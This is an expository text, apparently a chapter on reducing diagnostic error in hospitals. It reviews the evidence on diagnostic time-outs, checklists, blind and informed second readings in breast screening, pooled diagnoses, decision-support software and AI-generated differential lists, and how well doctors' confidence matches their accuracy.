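Guided reflection depends on a doctor remembering to start it, which is hard on a busy ward when the diagnosis already feels settled. A diagnostic time-out removes the need to remember, because it is a planned pause in which a clinician or team reviews the working diagnosis using a fixed set of questions. In *Developing, pilot testing, and refining requirements for 3 EHR-integrated interventions* (Garber, Garabedian and colleagues, 2023), a senior doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston said that after a few days with the same patient, it becomes "more difficult to rethink a new diagnosis if I'm not prompted".

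### The surgical model

The idea of diagnostic time-outs and checklists comes from surgery. Before the first cut, the surgical team stops and confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and the side of the body. The team does this before every operation, so the pause doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a mistake. Hartigan and colleagues cite a study by Haynes in which a surgical safety checklist reduced complications and deaths in hospital. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have since included the diagnostic time-out in their framework for better diagnosis in hospitals, according to Coverys' *Diagnostic Time Out*, an insurer's guide for clinicians.

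Comparing the diagnostic time-out with its surgical counterpart makes it look better than it should. In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues report the sceptics' objection that surgical checklists cover specific tasks, whereas a diagnostic checklist has to improve somebody's thinking. A surgical team can also answer its questions by reading a wristband or looking at a mark on the skin, but when a team pauses over a diagnosis, nobody in the room may know the answer. Surgery also has an obvious moment to stop. A diagnosis can form in the first minute and become more fixed over several days without ever being officially final, so hospitals have to choose when to pause.

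### A time-out step by step

The Hospitalist's *PHM 2024 Session Recap* describes a diagnostic time-out for children's wards. Anyone on the team can ask for one if the symptoms are unusual for the presumed diagnosis, if new results don't match it, or if they have a gut feeling that something is off. Routine updates with the nurse in charge can also lead to a time-out, since they cover trends in vital signs, the family's worries and what could go wrong.

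The senior doctor, the residents and the bedside nurse then meet for about five minutes, sometimes with a respiratory therapist, and follow a template in the electronic record. They start with the concern that prompted the meeting. They review the data, including the scans themselves, and ask whether any treatment could be hiding symptoms. Next they state the leading diagnosis with the evidence for and against it, name the diagnoses they must not miss, and ask whether a problem in a different organ system could cause the same signs and symptoms. They finish with a plan, which might be a fresh history and examination, more tests, closer monitoring or a call to a specialist.

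The presenters described a patient with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, who was not improving as expected. The time-out led the team to take another history and repeat the examination, and they discovered botulism, a rare paralysis caused by a bacterial toxin. They treated it promptly and the patient did well. In the presenters' other example, a child's heart rate had risen. The team gave more fluids and watched the fluid balance more closely, and the child went home on schedule.

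The Brigham team's version fits on a pocket card and took two to three minutes per simulated case. Its five steps are easiest to follow with a real patient, such as the Swiss patient with necrotizing fasciitis of the leg:

1. **Name the working diagnosis.** Erysipelas.
2. **Identify what fits and what doesn't.** Fever, redness and swelling fit. Blood-filled blisters fit less well.
3. **Discuss alternatives, including any that would be dangerous to miss.** A clot and necrotizing fasciitis both belong here.
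4. **Look for gaps and consider changing the plan.** The team could ask a surgeon to look at the leg, or check the skin every hour.
5. **Communicate the uncertainty.** The team tells the patient and writes in the record that erysipelas is only the most likely explanation.

The fifth step might have mattered most. When the team suspected a lung clot that night, a note expressing doubt about the skin infection could have prompted them to re-examine the leg. These answers are easy to give once you know how the case ended. Timing would also have been difficult, because the paediatric presenters advise against a time-out while a patient is deteriorating rapidly. This team would have needed to hold one earlier, when the case still looked like an ordinary skin infection.

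### Results on hospital wards

Clinicians who try time-outs tend to like them. In a year-long paediatric pilot, eight hospital clinicians reported that every time-out led to some new action and that more than half did not confirm the initial diagnosis. Only one time-out felt like a burden on their time. But the clinicians chose the cases themselves, mostly on intuition, and the pilot had no control group. They paused over patients whose diagnosis they already doubted, and might well have changed their plans without a template.

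In *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication*, Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues (2025) let bedside nurses on a 48-bed children's unit call diagnostic time-outs. Nurses called 13 in six months. Six led to further investigation and two to a higher level of care. Before the pilot, 28% of 90 surveyed nurses said that at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks would have benefited from a time-out. Some may have had the same patient in mind, but 13 time-outs in six months still looks low.

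Uptake was also a problem in a pilot among hospital doctors at a large teaching hospital in Michigan, which researchers designed after watching medical teams at work for hundreds of hours. Doctors admitting new patients could choose to use a diagnostic checklist, an app that suggested further diagnoses, a privacy screen, noise-cancelling headphones and a breathing exercise. They used the checklist in 17 of 44 shifts and the app in three. Their confidence and the number of diagnoses they wrote down did not change significantly, though they ordered more laboratory tests, an average of 6.1 per patient, up from 4.7. Some found the checklist too basic, and one experienced doctor preferred a mental routine. The pilot did not measure diagnostic errors, so it mainly shows that busy doctors will often skip an optional pause.

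The Brigham programme did measure errors. It combined a risk score that flagged patients in the electronic record, the five-step time-out, and a questionnaire asking patients whether they understood their diagnosis and thought it was correct. In an early test of the questionnaire, only 18 of 39 patients named the same main problem as their record. *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*, a conference abstract, reports results for 675 patients, about half from before the programme began and half from after. The estimated error rate fell from 20.9% to 16.5%, but the odds ratio was 0.84 with an interval from 0.48 to 1.47, so the data are compatible with anything from a halving of the odds of error to an increase of nearly 50%.

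The abstract describes the reduction as clinically meaningful, which seems generous. The Covid-19 pandemic began between the two periods and changed both the patients and the hospital. The doctors who judged whether each case contained an error had also taken part in the programme, which gave them a reason to see improvement. A summary of the same study by Garber, Lam and colleagues reports fewer harmful errors among high-risk patients, but only in subgroups that the researchers analysed after the fact. This evidence is weak, but it is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that time-outs reduce harm to patients.

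Better evidence may be on the way. ADEPT, a programme involving 15 American academic medical centres, routinely monitors for diagnostic errors and pilots remedies. The registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Achieving Diagnostic Excellence Through Prevention and Teamwork* gives a target of 7,200 patients and a completion date of September 2026. ADEPT compares error rates over time and does not assign patients at random, so it will have some of the Brigham study's weaknesses, though with far more patients. Its main new remedy is a structured conversation with a colleague, which is closer to a second opinion than to a time-out. A randomised pilot listed in Veeva's *Diagnostic Time Out* tests a time-out with checklists in family medicine and emergency care. It has only 114 participants and is meant to gauge doctors' reactions and help plan a larger study.

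### General prompts and lists of diagnoses

Time-outs usually rely on a checklist, which can be one of two kinds. A general checklist applies to any patient and reminds the doctor to think again. One example is TWED, which *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes as a way of getting doctors to question their first diagnosis. The letters stand for threat (to life or limb), what else, evidence, and dispositional factors such as tiredness. A differential diagnosis checklist names conditions that could explain a particular complaint, such as breathlessness, whereas doctors using TWED have to think of the alternatives themselves.

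Al-Khafaji and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2022 and found 25 checklists of both types. Fourteen studies had measured the effect on diagnosis. Seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. Studies with stronger designs reported a benefit less often. Two of the six randomised trials reported one, compared with four of the five before-and-after studies, counting the one with mixed results. Most studies took place outside real clinical work.

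Both of the successful randomised trials involved reading images or tracings. In one, doctors interpreting heart tracings corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and 4% without one. In the other, which used X-rays with several abnormalities, a checklist raised the share of them that clinicians found from 41.9% to 50.1%. Someone reading a heart tracing can work through a list of things to measure, and each item directs attention to something visible. Asking "What else could this be?" helps much less. In the review, checklists of concrete tasks reduced errors in five of seven studies, and those aimed at the doctor's thinking did so in four of ten. Some studies count in both groups, and the reviewers admit that their sorting was subjective.

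General prompts have done poorly elsewhere too. The SLOW tool did not improve accuracy. One study found higher scores with TWED (18.5 out of 50, compared with 12.5), but a similar study with more cases found no benefit. Lists of diagnoses have done better, though not always. In a study by Shimizu, symptom-specific lists raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, while a general checklist did not help. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, found that lists made no significant difference.

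A checklist of diagnoses can help only if it includes the right one, and no printed list can include everything. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on what happens when the right diagnosis is missing. The researchers asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. The students could choose from 30 examinations and tests. One group gave only a final diagnosis. Another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for only half of the cases. The researchers told this group that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

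| | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List including the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The drop in accuracy from 49% to 43% was not statistically significant, so the incomplete list may have done no harm. But the list made students significantly more confident without making them more accurate, even though they knew it could be incomplete.

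Students who received only the prompt often thought of the correct diagnosis and then rejected it, as Norman's emphasis on knowledge would predict. They wrote it down in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%. Students with the incomplete list wrote it down almost as often (66%) but chose it in only 43% of cases. Perhaps the diagnoses on the list made their own idea look less plausible, although the groups were too small to be sure.

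### Lists generated by AI

When an AI assistant offers five possible diagnoses, it is producing a differential diagnosis checklist for one patient. Kämmer's results suggest that such lists should help on average. If a list as good as o1's at triage in the Boston emergency study (about 67%) affected clinicians as the printed ones affected these students, the expected accuracy would be:

(0.67 × 75%) + (0.33 × 43%) ≈ 64%

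That compares with 49% for students without any aid. On the same assumptions, a list would need to contain the right diagnosis only about one time in five to break even.

This calculation is probably too favourable to AI. Kämmer's team decided which cases would lack the correct answer and balanced them across two versions of the list. An AI model is more likely to leave out the right diagnosis when the case is unusual or the notes are misleading, which is when a doctor most needs help. The students were also diagnosing fairly typical presentations, and experienced doctors have more knowledge to fall back on.

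The average also doesn't show what happens in the remaining third of cases, where the AI's list lacks the answer. A doctor given such a list might be no worse at diagnosis than a doctor with no list, but would probably feel surer of the result. A short list tailored to the patient, with reasons attached, may well be more persuasive than 17 names in alphabetical order. The doctor should therefore treat the AI's suggestions as candidates to test and add at least one more. A printed list for the patient's main symptom could help here. It is much cruder than the AI's list, but a misleading triage note can't change its contents. None of these studies tested using the two lists together.

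### What should start the pause

Doctors' doubts are worth acting on. In *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021), senior residents identified 32 patients over six months whose diagnosis was still uncertain after a day in hospital. Doctors eventually ruled out the leading diagnosis in 16 of them. The tool being tested made no clear difference, since the leading diagnosis was ruled out in three of the seven patients for whom residents were meant to use it and in 13 of the other 25. The larger problem is that doctors who are sure of a wrong diagnosis have no doubt to prompt a pause, and their patients never enter such a study.

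The Brigham team tried to get around this with its risk score. The first version added up warning signs such as confusion, a language barrier, a transfer from another hospital or three or more specialist teams. A score below 2 was green, 2 to 5 was yellow and anything higher was red. Two clinicians checked it against ten patients and agreed with its rating in seven. In six, the rating stayed the same although they thought the risk was rising. One of these patients, a 65-year-old man with unexplained abdominal pain, deteriorated and died while his flag was still green. The team then added signs that appear during the hospital stay and gave each one a weight:

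risk score = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

Here each X is a risk factor and each a is its weight.

A flag helps only if a clinician agrees to stop. Lam, Dalal and colleagues, in *Development and Piloting of a Real-Time EHR-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error*, asked clinicians whether they would take a time-out for randomly chosen patients. They said yes for 7% of low-risk, 25% of moderate-risk and 54% of high-risk cases. Yellow and red flags together identified 92% of the cases in which clinicians wanted a pause, but also 58% of those in which they didn't. The test measured agreement with clinicians rather than actual errors, so if a doctor was confidently wrong and declined to pause, the flag counted as a false alarm. Garber and colleagues themselves warned that patients with many risk factors and an overconfident clinician could "slip through the cracks".

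Surgical teams pause at scheduled points, whether or not anyone is worried. A Northwestern University study, reported in AJMC's *Lower Diagnostic Error Rates Found Among Hospitalized Patients During Care Transitions*, suggests what such pauses might find in diagnosis. Doctors there hand over their patients every week. On the second day, the incoming doctor answered a questionnaire about one or two randomly selected patients and reported whether any diagnosis had changed. Of 1,011 patients, 184 had a changed diagnosis, and reviewers judged that 59 of these changes reflected an error. The most common cause was overlooking information already in the record.

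That is one error for every 17 patients. At two to five minutes per patient, a team would spend roughly 35 to 85 minutes on time-outs for every error present, even if it caught them all. Only ten of the errors caused harm, so the time spent per harmful error would be between 3 and 8.5 hours. This could be worthwhile on a ward with very sick patients, but a busy doctor would understandably resent it. The Northwestern doctors were also new to the case, so a team reviewing its own diagnosis might find fewer errors.

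An AI assistant makes it riskier to rely on a doctor's doubt to trigger a time-out. A doctor who is unsure about a patient may ask the assistant, receive a fluent wrong answer and stop worrying, and so never take the time-out. A patient's failure to respond to treatment, or a nurse's sense that something is off, would still be a reason to reconsider, however convincing the AI's explanation was. But these signs often come late, so they are little use to an emergency doctor who must decide within the hour whether to send someone home.

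For that doctor, the trigger could be the use of AI itself. A department could require a short pause whenever a clinician adopts a diagnosis they had not considered until the assistant suggested it. During the pause, the clinician would have to say which findings don't fit the diagnosis, working from the patient and the original record rather than the assistant's summary. This would catch some cases in which nobody feels any doubt, but it would also interrupt doctors whenever the AI had correctly suggested something they had missed. Attaching warnings only to doubtful answers would waste less time, if the software could identify them.

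## The case for second opinions

In a diagnostic time-out, the people who made the diagnosis also check it. A second opinion brings in someone else, who may think of a disease or notice a shadow on a scan that the first doctor missed, and who has no earlier conclusion to defend. Breast screening programmes have had second readers check so many women's mammograms that the benefits and drawbacks are clearer than for any remedy discussed so far. The benefits depend on the second reader making different mistakes from the first.

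### The arithmetic of independent errors

Suppose three doctors each decide whether a patient has a certain disease, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority wins. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one doctor doesn't make a mistake by another any more likely. The majority is right when all three doctors are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

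If three doctors are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4%. If they always err on the same patients, the vote doesn't help and the error rate stays at 20%. Real doctors fall somewhere in between, because they learned from similar textbooks, they may all read the same misleading note, and almost anyone would misdiagnose some patients. If the three gave identical answers in half of cases and erred independently in the other half, the majority would be wrong 15.2% of the time.

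Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each doctor is right only 40% of the time on a difficult type of case, the majority of three independent doctors will be right only 35.2% of the time. Weaker doctors can also outvote a stronger one. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 79.2% of the time.

*Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2016 study led by Ralf Kurvers that looked for this effect in more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. The researchers combined the doctors' independent judgments by taking either the majority's answer or the most confident doctor's. The group beat its best member only when its members were about equally accurate. Otherwise, relying on the best diagnostician worked better. Hospitals rarely know who that is, and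 Kurvers's team planned to study how to find out quickly.

### What second readers find

In most European breast screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), while in the United States usually only one does. Radiology Monthly (2019) summarises an analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues of 805,206 women screened at 33 English centres. Of the 7,055 cancers found, the second reader alone spotted 627, or about one in eleven. That is one extra cancer for roughly every 1,300 women whose mammograms were read twice.

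Adding a second reader also produces more false alarms. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations in a region that recalled a woman for more tests if either reader was suspicious. The second readers added 612 recalls. Of these women, 82 had cancer and 530 did not, or between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer. The first readers raised fewer than four for each cancer they found, as expected, since they had already caught most of the obvious cancers before the second readers' findings were added.

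Reading is a small part of the cost of screening. Coolen and colleagues put the whole examination at €66, with less than a tenth going to radiologists. But *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reported that each additional cancer detected through double reading cost about twice as much as the average cancer detected by a single reader.

Some of the extra cancers may also have been harmless. In the English data, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, compared with 22.0% of the others. The Dutch second readers also found mostly small or very early cancers. Finding these early might save lives, but some would never have caused illness, and those women were treated unnecessarily. These studies also can't show how carefully the first reader would have worked alone.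 Coolen's group points out that radiologists might read differently without a colleague to catch what they miss.

Second opinions have helped in pathology too. In a Chinese study of laboratory tests on breast cancer tissue, *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, single readings agreed with the reference score 80.93% of the time, and readings that included a second opinion agreed 90.91% of the time. The improvement is close to the one in the three-doctor example, though the similarity is partly coincidental. On one especially difficult sample, the misclassification rate fell from 82.93% to 46.34% with a second opinion, so nearly half of the readings were still wrong.

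When patients move to a specialist cancer centre, radiologists there often review scans made elsewhere. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study by Whorms and colleagues in which such reviews differed from the original reading in 16% of cases, changed the patient's care in 7% and found additional cancers in 4%. The second reader was more specialised than the first, so greater skill may account for much of the benefit. Hartigan and colleagues, however, describe the effect of second opinions on errors in pathology and radiology as variable, and warn doctors against relying too heavily on an authoritative consultant.

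### Blind and informed second reads

In breast cancer screening, a second reader can be either blind to the first reader's conclusion or informed of it. English screening software lets centres choose between the two, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compares them in 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, informed second readers also recalled her 74.7% of the time, and blind ones 69.8%. When the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, informed and blind second readers both recalled about 2.3% of women.

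So the informed readers were a little too ready to agree with a recall. This matters because English centres send disagreements to arbitration, a further review that decides whether to recall the woman. If the second reader goes along with a mistaken recall, that review may never take place. Blind reading was associated with slightly fewer recalls after arbitration (3.96% of women, against 4.16%) and about the same number of cancers detected. However, part of the difference probably came from the centres themselves, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, and first readers had no earlier opinion to influence them.

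The effect can be larger when disagreements between readers don't go to arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which screening detected 83% of cancers with blind second readers and 76% with informed ones, though blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

Outside screening, second opinions are usually informed, meaning that the second doctor already knows what the first one thinks. A consultant reads a referral letter or listens to a resident's summary, and both already contain a theory of what is wrong. The young woman in Croskerry's example who died of blood clots had received a second opinion, but the senior doctor considered the same question about pneumonia as the resident. A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis before forming their own is also giving an informed second opinion.

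The second doctor needs the history and test results, but could read them and write down a diagnosis before looking at the first doctor's conclusion. This takes a few more minutes, and it works only if the history is reasonably complete and doesn't reveal that conclusion.

### Settling disagreements

A second opinion may contradict the first, so hospitals need a way to settle disagreements. Of the English screening centres in the trial that supplied Cooper's data, 13 used a third reader, and 33 had a group of two or more readers reach a consensus. Arbitration can remove many of the false alarms that a second reader adds. In Taylor-Phillips's analysis, the first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, and recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised this to 6.19%. Arbitration brought it down to 4.08%, which spared about 17,000 women further tests. The arbiters may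 have wrongly dismissed cancers in some of these women, but *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that arbitration only minimally reduces the number of cancers found.

Consensus meetings take up specialists' time. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, 2022) audited a weekly meeting in Bath that reviewed recalls whether or not the two readers had agreed. Over 18 months, the group discussed 395 patients out of 2,673 mammograms and decided that 183 needed no further assessment. It recalled the other 212, of whom 51 had cancer.

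Rules for settling disagreements between doctors work best when there are few possible answers. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, a study of skin biopsies, used a third pathologist to break ties and took the middle diagnosis if all three disagreed. Taking the middle diagnosis is reasonable when the options run from harmless mole to invasive melanoma. But if one doctor suspects pneumonia, another a lung clot and a third heart failure, there is no middle diagnosis, and it is more sensible to order the test that would best distinguish these conditions.

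A second examination can serve the same purpose. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) describes a children's trauma programme in which a surgical doctor re-examined every admitted child each day, starting within 24 hours. Delayed diagnoses became less common, although the programme also gave each team member a set role, which may have helped. A repeat examination can reveal an injury that discussing the first examination would not.

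### Changed and corrected diagnoses

Studies often measure how frequently a second opinion differs from the first, which is easier than finding out who was right. The best-known example, *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), compared the initial and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians referred to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The final diagnosis was the same in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and distinctly different in 21%. Patients in the last group also cost significantly more to investigate and treat.

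In its announcement, the Mayo Clinic treated disagreement between the two diagnoses as a measure of diagnostic error. But the researchers took the clinic's own diagnosis as the standard, so they could not count cases in which its doctors had wrongly changed or wrongly confirmed a diagnosis. Doctors also tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, and new symptoms or test results may have appeared by the time of the second opinion. One in five is a plausible figure for how often a referral led to a very different diagnosis, but it is weak evidence of how often primary care doctors are wrong in general.

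In *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared the diagnoses that 1,204 Swiss patients received in the emergency department with their diagnoses up to two weeks later. The diagnosis had changed in 264 cases. In 98 of these the later diagnosis was only more precise, and in 65 it was a complication that nobody could have foreseen. That left 101 real discrepancies, not all of which were errors, since some diseases become recognisable only with time. The sorting was also uncertain, because the two physicians who did it agreed only moderately.

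Researchers can show that a second opinion corrected a mistake only if they have later evidence, such as a biopsy, an operation or the patient's recovery. Breast screening studies can use biopsy results, which is one reason their findings are more convincing than the Mayo figures. Many other diagnoses are never checked against later evidence.

### Working in pairs and pooling diagnoses

In *Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams*, Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2015) found that students diagnosed more accurately in pairs than alone, even though discussion might be expected to lose some of the benefit of the independent errors that blind reading preserves. They asked 88 fourth-year students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with breathing trouble, with 28 working alone and 60 in pairs. Students working alone got 50% of cases right, and the pairs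 got 67.8%.

The researchers then formed hypothetical pairs from the students who had worked alone, using the more confident member's answer for each pair. These pairs scored 56.7%. Discussion therefore improved scores beyond what this method achieved, perhaps because one student could fill a gap in the other's knowledge or question a weak argument. But the comparison used only one way of combining separate answers, in a small group of students who all had the same information. The benefit may also not carry over to a real ward, where the junior person may say nothing.

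Talking also raised the students' average confidence from 5.9 to 7.0 out of 10, but it didn't make them better at knowing when they were right. The difference in confidence between partners was a more useful signal, because it was larger when the pair was wrong. Pairs took about four and a half minutes per case, compared with just under two and a half for individuals, so counting both students, a pair used nearly four times as much working time.

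Doctors can also pool their diagnoses without meeting. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students submit ranked lists of diagnoses. The researchers gave a first choice 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, then added up the points. Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia, lung clot and heart failure, and another lists lung clot, heart failure and asthma. The totals are:

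- Lung clot: 1/2 + 1 = 1.5
- Pneumonia: 1
- Heart failure: 1/3 + 1/2 ≈ 0.83
- Asthma: 1/3 ≈ 0.33

Barnett's team counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time, groups of two about 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. More than half of the gain came from adding the second person. Pairs of non-specialists (77.7%) outperformed individual specialists working in their own field (66.3%). *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* reports a similar result for photographs of skin lesions, with eight non-experts together as accurate as one expert.

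Unlike the right answer in a yes-or-no vote, the correct diagnosis can come first without a majority, because doctors who are wrong often suggest different diseases. But pooling opinions cannot remove errors caused by information missing from the notes everyone reads. If a doctor forgets to ask about recent travel, eight colleagues reading the same notes won't know about it either. Barnett's study could not measure this shared source of error because everyone in it worked from the same written case.

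### Computer second opinions before language models

Doctors have had computer programs to consult for decades, some of which answer a single question. In one trial of 10,698 emergency patients, described by Abimanyi-Ochom and colleagues, software predicted whether each patient's heart muscle was short of blood and printed the prediction on the heart tracing. Hospitals admitted fewer patients without the problem and still admitted those who needed it.

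Other programs try to cover most of medicine. A doctor types in the patient's age, sex and main symptoms, and the program returns a list of possible diagnoses. According to the review *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, the right diagnosis was usually somewhere on the list, but most of the studies were weak, and none of the evidence showed that the programs did significantly better than clinicians.

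Doctors often did not use these tools. In a British study covering 8,995 cases, junior paediatric doctors tried to open a diagnostic website only 595 times. Doctors also did not always act on the diagnoses they were given. In another trial, emergency doctors received psychiatric diagnoses generated from a questionnaire their patients had filled in, but they rarely diagnosed or treated the conditions.

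Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, studied both ways doctors can misuse such advice, which are ignoring a correct suggestion (an omission error) and accepting a wrong one (a commission error). They gave 22 Japanese doctors 16 vignettes, with two minutes for each. Half of the doctors also saw an AI program's list of ten diagnoses for each case, which included the right one in only eight of the 16. Among doctors who saw the lists, 70.2% of the diagnoses they wrote down were on them, compared with 55.1% among those who did not.

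When the program's list lacked the right answer, 56% of the diagnoses written by doctors who had seen the list were still on it. That was about 15 percentage points more than among doctors without the list, so the program probably misled some doctors. They had some sense of when it was wrong, since they used it less in those cases, but several said they couldn't always tell.

The order in which people worked may explain part of both errors. Most residents and senior doctors wrote their own diagnoses before looking at the list. Doctors who do this may accept only the suggestions that fit what they already think, and so pass over a correct one. Most interns looked at the list soon after reading the case, when they had less of their own thinking to compare it with. A correct suggestion can also be hard to pick out when it is eighth in a list of ten.

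The most rigorous test of such a program was the DDX-BRO trial, which Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*. It took place in four Swiss emergency departments, with the same 1,204 patients that Marcin's group later studied, all of whom had abdominal pain, fever, fainting or vague symptoms. The departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, a well-studied program of this kind, and nurses reminded the residents to use it straight after examining each patient.

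The main outcome was a warning sign of a poor diagnosis within two weeks: a changed diagnosis, unplanned medical care, unexpected intensive care or death. It occurred in 18% of patients both with and without the program (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). This makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one, especially as the outcome was a crude measure. When reviewers checked a sample of patients with a warning sign, they found a missed diagnostic opportunity in only 54%.

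Residents skipped the program for only 40 of the 559 patients, so lack of use doesn't explain the result. One likely reason is that residents already got a second opinion by discussing every case with a senior doctor. The program added a third, and might do more for a doctor working alone. The program also doesn't seem to have broadened the doctors' thinking much, or at least not what they wrote down. They recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients with the program and 78% without it.

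The program's opinion was also less independent than it looked, because the residents decided which symptoms to enter. If the clinic doctor who missed cauda equina syndrome had entered constipation and abdominal pain but left out the tingling legs, the program would have had the same incomplete information. A language model that reads the whole record, as o1 did in Boston, depends less on what one doctor chooses to enter, but it can't use a symptom that nobody asked about.

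## The case for feedback on diagnostic accuracy

Most doctors get very little feedback on how their past diagnoses turned out. Such feedback should help them learn which kinds of case they get wrong and how much to trust their own confidence. It comes later than a second opinion, which can correct a diagnosis while the patient is still waiting for treatment.

### How confidence drifts from accuracy

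Suppose an emergency doctor diagnoses a man with indigestion and sends him home, and two days later a hospital across town treats him for a heart attack. The first doctor may never hear about it. In Op-Med's *What is Constructive Feedback in Medicine?*, Ashley Meyer, a cognitive psychologist, and Hardeep Singh point out that misdiagnosed patients may go elsewhere, and the doctor who made the mistake learns nothing. Without other information, most clinicians assume they were right, according to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Feedback, on the Learning Curve to Improved Diagnosis*.

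In *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, Meyer and Singh (2016) argue that a doctor's confidence determines how they pursue a diagnosis. Overconfident doctors stop asking questions, order too few tests and don't consult a colleague, while underconfident doctors order unnecessary tests and referrals. Meyer and Singh were commenting on an experiment in which British family doctors, with no time limit, failed to ask simulated patients about further symptoms of possible lung cancer. They suggest that misplaced confidence could explain such failures, though the experiment did not test this.

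### Calibration and discrimination

Doctors, like AI systems, are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a doctor makes 20 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence, and 14 prove right:

accuracy = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

overconfidence = 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points

At 90% confidence, the doctor should have expected two mistakes in 20 diagnoses but made six. The doctor may not learn of all six. If four of the misdiagnosed patients go elsewhere and everyone else comes back, the doctor sees 14 correct diagnoses in 16 patients, or 88%, and 90% confidence seems about right.

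Discrimination is the ability to be surer when right than when wrong. A doctor can have good calibration without it, or the reverse. Here are two imaginary doctors who each get 14 of 20 diagnoses right:

| | Confidence in the 14 right diagnoses | Confidence in the 6 wrong ones | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 70% | 70% | 70% | None |
| Doctor B | 95% | 75% | 89% | 19 points |

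Doctor A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which six patients to reassess. Doctor B, though badly overconfident, could catch every error by rechecking the six least certain diagnoses. But doctors who feel 75% sure may not recheck anything, so Doctor B also needs better calibration to know when to act. A clinician reviewing an AI's answers also needs discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

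### How well doctors judge themselves

In 2013 Meyer, Singh and colleagues published an experiment with 118 American general internists. Each diagnosed two easier and two harder vignettes, which revealed the case in stages: history, physical examination, general tests and finally definitive tests. At each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If those ratings are read as percentages, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested.

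In CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, Singh describes the physicians' certainty on the hardest cases as "really high", which is a strong description of 6.4 out of 10. It is more worrying that their confidence fell so little when their accuracy dropped sharply. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the cases. Doctors who are usually right in practice, and so rate their confidence at about 7 for most cases, will look very overconfident on cases that almost everyone gets wrong. The experiment is good evidence that doctors don't notice difficulty very well, but weaker evidence of how overconfident they are in ordinary practice.

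Other studies of written cases and images find that confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, accuracy ranged from 35% to 70% depending on the case, while average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that internal medicine residents wanted to look something up or ask for help in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

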